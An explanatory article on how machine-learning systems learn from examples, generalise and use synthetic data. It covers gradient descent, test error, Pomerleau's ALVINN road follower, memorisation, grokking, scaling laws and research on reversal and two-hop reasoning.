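# How AI systems learn from examples, generalise to new situations and train on synthetic data

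## What counts as experience for a learning system

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program acquires its behaviour from data. Programmers usually cannot state the rules for recognising a face or keeping a car in its lane, so they write a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers until the program's outputs match a collection of known answers. Chatbots, image recognisers and driverless cars all work this way, and must then handle sentences, pictures and streets that were not in the collection. Researchers call correct performance on such new cases generalisation. Developers now train many systems partly on synthetic data, which is material produced by a program, a simulator or another model.

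### Task, measure and experience

The field still quotes the definition of learning from a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997), which says that a program learns if its performance at some task, as judged by some measure, improves with experience. The claim that a program learns has no definite meaning until someone specifies the task, the measure and the experience. In Mitchell's example, the task is playing checkers, the measure is the percentage of games won in the world tournament, and the experience is the program playing against itself.

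A game-playing program that practises against itself encounters the positions its own style of play leads to, but a tournament opponent may lead it into different ones. Mitchell therefore asks of any learning system whether its training experience is representative of the performance goal. Much of what goes wrong with such systems happens because their training experience is unrepresentative.

"Experience" here is a technical term for the data a program's adjustments depend on. It does not mean consciousness, and how this data compares with human experience is a separate question.

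### How one example changes a model

An example is one item that a system trains on, such as a labelled photograph, a passage of text or a recorded drive. In the checkers program it is a board position paired with a value. Mitchell's program scores a position by counting six things (the pieces on each side, the kings on each side, and the pieces under threat on each side), multiplying each count by a weight and adding the results to a constant. That makes seven adjustable numbers, which are the model's parameters, or weights; large language models have billions. Training changes only the parameters, so they must hold everything the program has learned.

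Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The usual method is gradient descent. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A model with one parameter shows the whole operation. Suppose a steering program receives a number x, which is how far the centre of the road lies to the right of the centre of the image. The program outputs a right turn of w·x, where the parameter w starts at 1. In one training example, x = 2 and the correct turn is y = 3.

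- The model outputs 1 × 2 = 2, so the error y − w·x is 1.
- With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is 0.5.
- The slope of the loss with respect to w is −x × error = −2. Raising w would lower the loss.
- With a step size of 0.1, the new value of w is 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2.
- The model now outputs 2.4, and the loss has dropped to 0.18.

Mitchell's rule for the checkers weights has exactly this form. It changes each weight by a small constant, "say 0.1", times the feature times the error. The constant has to be small because with a step size of 0.6, the same example would move w to 2.2 and the output to 4.4, which is further from 3 than the original output, and repeating the example would increase the error further.

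If this were the only example, repeated steps would bring w to 1.5 and the loss to zero. If we add another example, with x = 1 and a correct turn of 1, no value of w fits both. The average loss is lowest at w = 1.4, which is slightly wrong on each. A neural network has many more parameters, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed curve to it and passes on the result. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter by working backwards from the output, and each parameter is then updated in the same way as w.

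Even in the textbook's introductory example, checkers, the model helps produce the values it trains on, because nobody knows the true value of a position in the middle of a game. Mitchell assigns 100 to a won final position, −100 to a lost one and 0 to a draw. For any earlier position, the training value is the model's current estimate for the position that follows. Over many games, the known final values spread back to the estimates for earlier positions.

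### Training error and test error

The training distribution is the mix of situations the examples come from, including how often each occurs. Developers want a low average loss over that whole distribution, but they can only compute the average over the examples they have. This average, the training error, understates the loss over the whole distribution because training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Memorisation is storing particular examples without a rule that covers them. A program that stored every example and its answer in a table would have a training error of zero but could not handle any other input.

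Developers therefore set some examples aside as a test set and keep them out of the training. The average loss on these is the test error, and the gap between it and the training error indicates how much of the apparent learning fails to carry over to new examples. In a medical example from Mitchell, a program used 9,714 pregnancy records, each with 215 features, to learn 18 rules for predicting emergency Caesarean sections. One rule covers women with no previous vaginal delivery, an abnormal second-trimester ultrasound and a badly positioned baby at admission. Of the women who fitted it, 26 of 41 (63%) in the training records had the operation, compared with 12 of 20 (60%) in the test records. The rule seems to have held up, but one patient more or fewer would move the test figure by five points, so the numbers are too small to measure the gap precisely.

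Results on a test set drawn from the same mix as the training set apply only to that mix. Researchers call cases out-of-distribution when they differ from the training distribution in kind or in frequency. A change in frequency alone can raise the error rate considerably. Suppose a driving model makes an error on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and 5% of the training mix is foggy. Its overall error rate on that mix is just under 2%. In a harbour town where half the images are foggy, the rate is 10.5%, even though the model was trained on some foggy images and its error rate on them has not changed.

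A model's error on cases that differ in kind from its training examples may never have been measured. The one-parameter steering model, fitted to offsets of 1 and 2, will output a turn of 14 for an offset of 10, with no indication that 10 is outside the range it was fitted to.

### Where the examples come from

The opening chapter of a deep-learning textbook, *Introduction*, gives observational data and interactions with an environment as two typical forms of experience. Generated examples now matter enough to count as a third form.

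Recorded examples, such as web pages, photographs and logs of human driving, have the great advantage of coming from things that really happened. But they are limited to what somebody recorded, and rare events are rare in the recordings too. When a task requires labels, people often have to add them by hand.

A system can also learn from its own actions and their results, for example by making moves in a game, writing programs or steering a car. Unlike with recorded data, the situations it learns from depend on its current parameters. A system that drives badly ends up in ditches and can learn about them, and as it improves, it ends up in fewer. Its data therefore covers its own mistakes, which recordings of a competent driver would not. Making those mistakes on a public road is expensive, which is one reason so much of this learning takes place in simulators.

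Generated examples come from a program, a simulator or a model. They can be quick to produce, and their labels can be exact, since a program that draws an eye also sets the direction of the gaze. Quanta Magazine's *Neural Networks Need Data to Learn. Even If It's Fake* describes a project that produced a million images of eyes at 23 milliseconds each. A network trained on them did as well as the same network trained on real photographs. Microsoft researchers built 100,000 synthetic faces from scans of 500 people. However, a generator covers only the variation that its makers wrote into it or that it picked up from recordings. When models train on model output over several generations, they can lose variety and accuracy, an effect known as model collapse.

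The categories overlap. A checkers program playing itself learns from its own actions, in positions that no person ever set up.

### The stages of training

Developers usually train a large language model in stages, and the mix of experience changes from one to the next.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a passage of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Developers can train on vast amounts of recorded text because the text contains the answers and nobody needs to label it. They also mix in generated text. The model's own actions ordinarily play no part,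 because the next token in the passage stays the same whatever the model predicts.

In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. People may have written the answers, which makes them recorded examples, or another model may have generated them. Developers can also have the model answer the questions itself, keep the answers that pass a check and train on those. The arithmetic of the update is the same as in pretraining.

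In reinforcement learning, a system learns from its own actions. The model produces an output and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score often comes from a verifier such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, which checks the answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and passes twice, with each pass scoring 1 and each failure 0. The average score is 0.25. A common scheme subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts for 0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The update then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to these values. No one has to supply a correct solution, but if all eight attempts fail, every attempt counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems may be recorded or generated.

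### Pomerleau's road follower

Most of these issues already arose in a network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one unit indicating whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of them representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 36,600 weights.

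Real photographs were impractical because the network needed roads in many conditions, and changing the camera angle would have meant collecting a new set. Pomerleau instead wrote a generator that produced 1,200 synthetic road images with varied positions, lighting and noise. He also guarded against a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in use. One output had to indicate whether the road was lighter than its surroundings. Since this rarely changes between images, the network could have scored well by copying the corresponding input, so he set that input at random early in training.

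After 40 passes through the images, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90% of the time on new simulated roads, which came from the same distribution as its training data. The more important test was outside that distribution, where the network drove the van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. A hand-written system had driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but it took many months to develop, while the network took half an hour to train. Real and simulated roads looked much alike at such low resolution, which helps explain why the training transferred.

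In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that differences between synthetic and real images often led to poor driving. A network trained on synthetic roads that curved less than the test road had trouble with a sharp bend. Simulating roads with several lanes would have required a far more complicated generator, so he turned to recorded experience. He trained the network on live camera images, with a human driver's steering as the correct answer.

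This caused two problems. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of returning there after an error, and a long straight stretch could make the network lose what it had learned about curves. Pomerleau generated more examples from the recorded ones. Software shifted each image sideways to create 14 additional views, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres off its line, and corrected the steering to match. To keep some older scenes in the training, he used a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time. About 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving, were enough, so the network learned from roughly 50 camera images and 700 altered copies. It could then drive at 20 miles per hour on stretches of road that were not in its training data. The shifted images simulated steering errors, and the network never trained on the results of its own steering.

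Networks trained on real images can also learn shortcuts. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau described a network trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in the training direction but swerved from side to side in the other direction, where the ditch was on its left. He examined the weights and found only weak detectors for the road itself, because the network had been steering mainly by the ditch.

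## How fitting examples leads to right answers on new ones

Pomerleau's first road-following network had about thirty times as many weights as training images. A model with far more weights than examples can usually fit them in countless ways, many of which give wrong answers on new cases. A model overfits when it matches its examples so closely, including their errors and chance patterns, that it does badly on new cases. Yet large networks routinely reach a training error near zero and still do well on new cases from the same distribution.

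### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues measured how much such networks can memorise. They used the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on random labels, which leave no pattern to learn. The table gives results without any of the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

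| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would score 10%. The networks had memorised the random labels almost completely, taking only a little longer than they took to learn the true ones. Even on a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes, training accuracy reached 95.20%. Adding altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels to 89.05%, but most of the generalisation happens without these aids.

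The older explanation of generalisation relied on limits to what a model can fit. The main measure of these limits is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a model can fit perfectly whatever their labels. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, illustrates it with a spam filter and 50 emails. There are about a quadrillion ways to sort 50 emails into spam and not spam, and a filter with a VC dimension of 50 can reproduce any of them.

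We can use this number to calculate how many training examples would guarantee a similar error rate on new ones. For 99% confidence that the filter's error on new emails is within five percentage points of its training error, the standard formula that Rohlfs gives requires about two million training emails. For a model that can fit any labelling of 50,000 images, it requires about two billion images.

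The bound is weak because it has to hold for the worst function the model could represent. With the same network and training procedure, Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones. A bound that depends only on the network must hold in both cases, so it can't be lower than about 90 points.

### A preference for simple solutions

Many settings of the parameters fit the training examples perfectly, and training ends at one of them. According to most current accounts, it tends to end at a simple one.

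Linear models show how such a preference can arise without anyone designing it. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with inputs 2 and 1 and the answer 5. The weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) all fit the example exactly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 2 to 1 and end at (2, 1). Of all the exact solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. Small weights keep the output from changing much when the input changes a little.

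Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this behaviour is unique to neural networks. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits one, because a line fits the data with the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the model uses the higher powers to fit the noise. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, a long-established statistical method, perfectly fitted CIFAR-10 with some labels altered and still classified new images reasonably well.

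Researchers disagree about where the preference for simple solutions comes from in deep networks. Gradient descent is one possible source. Wilson points instead to experiments in which people drew parameters at random until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. He infers that simple solutions occupy much more of the parameter space than complicated ones, so most search methods will find them.

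### Double descent

In statistics textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It falls while the model learns real patterns, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In many systems, the error falls again once the model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made this pattern, called double descent, widely known in 2019, although Wilson traces it to work by physicists in 1989.

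A small calculation shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the right answer is always the average of two inputs, and we have two examples. The first has inputs (1, 1) and is correctly labelled 1. The second has inputs (1, 1.1) and is wrongly labelled 1.2 instead of 1.05.

- A model with two weights can fit both examples in only one way, with the weights −1 and 2. For new inputs (2, 1) it outputs 0, when the right answer is 1.5.
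- Now add a third input that is 1 for the faulty example and 0 otherwise. Many sets of weights fit, and the smallest is about 0.49, 0.51 and 0.15. For the new case the model outputs 1.49.

The larger model still reproduces the wrong answer on its training example, but the third weight holds almost all of the error, and the other two are nearly correct. This result depends on a convenient choice of third input, because the error would spoil the answers on new cases if that input were large there too.

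*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites a critique of double descent by Alicia Curth and colleagues. For several older methods, such as decision trees, Curth and colleagues counted the parameters a model effectively uses and found that the error curve returned to the familiar U shape, with no second descent. They did not examine deep networks.

### What a bound can now guarantee

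Wilson's case that existing theory covers all this rests on a bound that depends on the trained model and not on everything the network could have become. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples and K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, in a code chosen before looking at the data. A network that fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 5,000 bits has an error of at most 19% on new cases, with 95% confidence. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a model needs about 166,000 bits, and the bound comes out above 100%, which promises nothing. The formula therefore separates Zhang's two experiments, as the VC dimension could not. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters,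 and that related bounds now give informative limits for language models with billions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that simplicity explains the result. The classical theorems hold for any distribution of data, provided the new cases come from the same one. The compression bound, however, is tight only if some model that fits the data is short in the chosen code, and a change of code can make a short model long. They therefore think that calling such models "simple" obscures an assumption about the data. Their objection does not affect the mathematics, because the guarantee holds whenever a compressed model fits. But it remains unclear why models of photographs and text compress so well. Wilson's answer is an observation that both real data and trained networks lean towards low complexity. The guarantee also does not extend beyond the training distribution, where the simplest rule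 that fits the examples may be wrong.

Other researchers bound the error using the path that training takes through the parameter space. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes bounds that shrink when successive parameter settings lie close together. Most of these bounds also contain a term for how strongly the path depends on the particular training examples, and nobody knows how to compute a usable value for it with the optimisers that developers use. The newest versions replace that term with an assumption that swapping a few examples would change the path only slightly. The survey compares the forms of these bounds but gives no numerical values for real networks, so for now the compression approach is more useful.

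### Grokking: from memorised answers to a rule

In a few small tasks, researchers have watched a network go from memorising answers to using a general rule. The best-studied of these tasks is modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 hours past a full turn.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of such operations with some entries missing. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4. In their best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division on a clock of 97. It answered nearly all the training items correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to fill in the missing entries. Power and colleagues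 called this late jump grokking.

The wait depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, when the model trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the wait by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On one of the more complicated operations, the model never generalised, even with 95% of the table.

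Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned in this way. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the additions on a clock of 113, and it generalised after around 10,000 passes through the data. From its weights they recovered this procedure for adding a and b:

1. The network turns each number into a position on a circle, stored as a cosine and a sine. For a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
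2. It multiplies these values together, following the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for sines. This yields the position of a + b. A full turn changes nothing on a circle, so 130 lands on the same point as 17.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

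One value of k would be enough in principle, but for any single k some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's 1. Different wrong answers score this high for different values of k, so when the scores are added, the right answer has a clearly higher total.

Nanda and colleagues then intervened in the network to check whether it used this procedure. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell. These results are unusually strong evidence that a network uses a particular rule.

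They also tracked how the rule developed during training by measuring the loss with only the key frequencies kept, which shows how well the rule works by itself, and with only those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network does without it. Both measures changed steadily well before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training answers. The circular procedure then formed alongside them, and finally the memorised answers faded because training included weight decay, which constantly pulls every parameter towards zero. Test accuracy rose only in this last phase, when the memorised answers no longer interfered.

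In Nanda's experiments, grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar pressure. Power's best-known run grokked without weight decay, so other features of training must be able to produce the effect too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can also lead a network to a different mechanism for the same task.

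The long delay depends partly on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced the delay in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression.

### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the capacity of language models in bits in *How much do language models memorize?* They separated what a model contains about its particular dataset from what it contains about the process that produced the data. Random data has no general pattern to learn, so everything a model retains from it is memorised. For GPT-style models, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

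At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Suppose a token of ordinary text takes 4 bits to store once the model has predicted what it can from its general knowledge of the language. The model would then be full after 900 million tokens. Developers commonly train a model of this size on 20 billion tokens or more, so it can store less than a twentieth of its training text and must use general patterns for the rest. When Morris and colleagues trained models on text, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised individual passages less and began to generalise.

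The figure of 3.6 is specific to their set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for another family of transformers trained on random labels. At that capacity, the billion-parameter model would be full after about 200 million tokens.

Lack of room to memorise cannot be the only reason a network learns a rule. Nanda's network had over 200,000 parameters, and the answers to its 3,800 or so training sums take up about 26,000 bits. Even at the lower estimate of capacity, it could have stored them several times over. Weight decay made the rule preferable to memorising.

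### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) argues that some memorisation is necessary for accuracy. By Feldman's definition, a model has memorised an example's label to the extent that it is more likely to give that label when the example is in the training set than when it isn't.

His argument starts from the fact that natural categories contain many rare types. Most photographs of birds show common species in common poses, but many unusual kinds appear only once. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 training examples are the only ones of their type, and that each of these types makes up about one in 100,000 cases in the world. Together, these types account for 20% of new cases, and a model that ignored every one-off example would have little information about them.

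A model cannot distinguish a rare type from a labelling mistake using a single example. Memorising a mistake does little damage because it affects only the few new cases that closely resemble it, while failing to memorise a rare type leads to errors on all cases of that type. So it is best to fit both, as networks with zero training error do. The benefit depends on how many cases belong to rare types. If nearly all belonged to common types, memorising one-off examples would gain almost nothing. In a later experiment on image collections, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that leaving memorised examples out of training lowered a network's accuracy on new images, as the theory predicts.

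### What ten times more data buys

For language models, the gain from more examples follows a fairly regular curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for the loss on new text to the results of several hundred training runs. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected version is

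L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second is the cost of having too few parameters and the third the cost of having too little data.

For a model with a billion parameters:

| Training tokens | Cost of limited data | Total loss |
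|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 200 billion | 0.15 | 2.33 |
| 2 trillion | 0.07 | 2.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.17 |

Using ten times as much data always cuts the third term by 57%, because 10^0.3658 is about 2.32. The original exponent of 0.28 gave a cut of 48%, so data is somewhat more valuable under the corrected exponent. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.20, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 8.0% to 9.8%. The second lowers the loss by only 0.09. To lower it much further, the developer would have to enlarge the model.

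The constants apply to one kind of text and one way of training, and the formula assumes that no text is repeated. It also describes how well a model predicts text on average, and a small change in that average can hide a large change on a particular task. In the grokking experiments, test accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect while the model trained on a fixed set of examples.

### Which documents an answer draws on

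How much a model relies on stored passages or general procedures also depends on the question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They estimated the influence of each of 5 million pretraining documents on each answer, meaning how much the answer's probability would change if that document counted for slightly more in training.

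For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer, but many showed how to carry out the calculation, in words or in computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. The models seem to have learned a method from many worked examples, much as Nanda's network learned to add, although nobody has identified this method in their weights.

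The influence figures are approximations. The 5 million documents are also a small part of the models' training data, so some documents containing the answers to the mathematical questions may have been outside the sample. However, the same sample contained the answers to many of the factual questions.

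## How far beyond its examples a model can go

People often say that neural networks interpolate but cannot extrapolate, meaning that they fill in answers between their training examples and fail outside them. The claim is hard to test because "between" can mean different things.

### What counts as between the examples

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the usual geometric definition, in which a new case is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples and an extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For the steering model fitted to offsets of 1 and 2, the hull is the range from 1 to 2, so an offset of 1.4 is interpolation and an offset of 10 is extrapolation. If each example consists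 of two numbers, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

An image consists of thousands of numbers, and a new image falls outside the hull if it lies beyond all the examples in even one direction. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, enclosing most new points takes about 2^(d/2)/d examples, according to a theorem the paper cites. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion examples. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, for which the formula gives a number with more than 450 digits.

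Balestriero and colleagues also measured real images, which are not spread evenly through a ball. They randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each ImageNet photograph. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Networks classify images outside the hull well, so in this sense they routinely extrapolate successfully.

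Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test cases lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. An image can therefore be outside the hull when described by its pixels but inside it when described by what the network has computed, so saying that a model "only interpolates" means little without specifying the description. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples was more closely related to accuracy than hull membership was. Closeness also depends on the description. For example, two sums with different numbers have little in common as strings of symbols but are near neighbours for a network that has learned to add. Whether a network can handle a new case therefore depends on what it learned to represent, which depends largely on its examples.

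### How often a concept appears

Some image models trained on captioned photographs can sort pictures into categories that nobody fine-tuned them on. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification, which suggests the model has had no examples of the category. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues checked this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They estimated how often each concept occurred in pretraining collections such as LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images, and compared the counts with the models' accuracy on 17 classification datasets. They also examined image search and image generation.

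Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly equal steps each time the number of examples was multiplied by the same factor. Suppose that multiplying the number of examples by ten adds 15 percentage points. A concept with 100 images and 30% accuracy would need 1,000 images to reach 45%, 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 75%. The relationship held when the researchers controlled for how closely the test images resembled the pretraining images. Rare concepts may still be harder for other reasons. For example, a rare bird often looks much like several other birds.

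This pattern would be very discouraging if a model also needed many examples of every combination of concepts. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), looked at pictures with combinations of objects that never occurred together in the pretraining data. They could predict CLIP's performance on these pictures from how often each object had occurred separately. The model had learned the objects separately and could recognise them in new combinations.

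### How varied the examples are

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested the effect of variety on a small pattern task. Each prompt contains three symbols that form a pattern, followed by the first two symbols of a second group. After "cup, key, cup, pen, hat" the correct next symbol is "pen", because the first group has the pattern ABA. After "cup, key, key, pen, hat" it is "hat", because the pattern is ABB. The symbols are arbitrary and change with every prompt.

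A model can solve this by checking whether the third symbol matches the first or the second. To find out whether a model had an abstract marker for the result of that check, Li and Webb changed its internal activity. They averaged the activity at the third symbol separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activity at that position and added the ABB average, without changing the symbols. If the model uses such a marker, it should now give the answer that the ABB pattern requires. They called the share of prompts where this happened the flip rate, and measured it when each model first reached 95% accuracy.

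| What they varied | Low variety | Flip rate | High variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different symbols | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of symbols tied to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last row comes from biased training data, in which some symbols appeared only as A and others only as B. When every symbol was restricted in this way, a model could take the shortcut of looking up which role the third symbol usually played. Accuracy on new prompts with the same bias was nearly perfect, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. When Li and Webb swapped the roles, models trained on 100 fully biased symbols failed, but models trained on far more symbols still answered correctly. With thousands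 of symbols, learning one comparison is presumably easier than learning thousands of separate associations.

Longer training could partly make up for low variety. Models trained on only 50 or 100 symbols first solved the task without the abstract marker and acquired it much later. This delay resembles grokking and occurred without weight decay. The design of the network mattered less than the data. Even a plain network without attention, the component that lets a transformer draw information from earlier tokens, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. These were small models on an artificial task, and it is still unknown whether the same conditions govern what large language models learn from mixed text.

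A variety of situations can matter more than the quality of each example. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion parameters on planning problems such as stacking blocks. They trained some versions on efficient plans from a conventional planning program and others on sequences of random but legal moves. The models trained on random moves generally learned the rules of the environment better, including which moves were legal in each position. Efficient plans cover only a narrow range of positions, much as the recordings of Pomerleau's competent driver never showed the car returning to the middle of the road.

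### Putting known facts together

Language models have had more trouble recombining facts than image models have had recombining objects. A two-hop question requires using one fact to find another. For example, answering "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires finding Tesla's age, 86, and then the element with that number, radon. A model that writes out intermediate steps can write 86 and use it for the second lookup. A model that must answer immediately has to retrieve both facts in a single pass through its layers, finding the age early enough for later layers to use it.

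Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested this in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) by fine-tuning models on invented facts, so the combined answer could not have been in the pretraining text. When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models learned each fact and could combine them if they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance if they didn't.

Newer models do better on facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions without writing out any reasoning, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly. These results do not conflict with Balesni's, because popular facts occur in many documents and wordings, whereas Balesni's invented facts appeared only in the fine-tuning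 data.

A model that learns a single fact in one direction may fail to recall it in the other, a failure called the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could say what Hawthorne had composed, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give his name than a random one. When tested on real people, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

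Next-token prediction, the usual training method, helps explain the gap. Training on the sentence about Hawthorne raises the probability of the title after his name, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of his name after the title. A model trained differently should then show a smaller gap, and Shen Nie and colleagues found one in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). Their model learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides. It beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a Chinese poem, although it was worse at supplying the next one.

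Developers can also add reversed or reworded versions of each fact to the training text. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit on what neural networks can represent. But if a newer model answers a famous reversal question correctly, that is weak evidence that the problem has gone, because the model's training text may contain the fact in both directions.

### Learning from the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, someone can invent a code, show the model three words with their coded forms, and ask it to encode a fourth. The examples change the values the network computes as it produces its answer, and their effect ends when they leave the prompt.

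In the pattern task, for example, the model has to infer ABA or ABB from a single example in the prompt. In the transformer that Li and Webb examined, three attention heads (units that draw information from earlier tokens) connected the third symbol with its earlier match and recorded the role it played. Later layers used that record to select one of the last two symbols as the answer. The model applied a general procedure, stored in its parameters during training, to the particular case in the prompt. It needed varied training to learn that procedure, so this way of handling new tasks also depends on the training examples.

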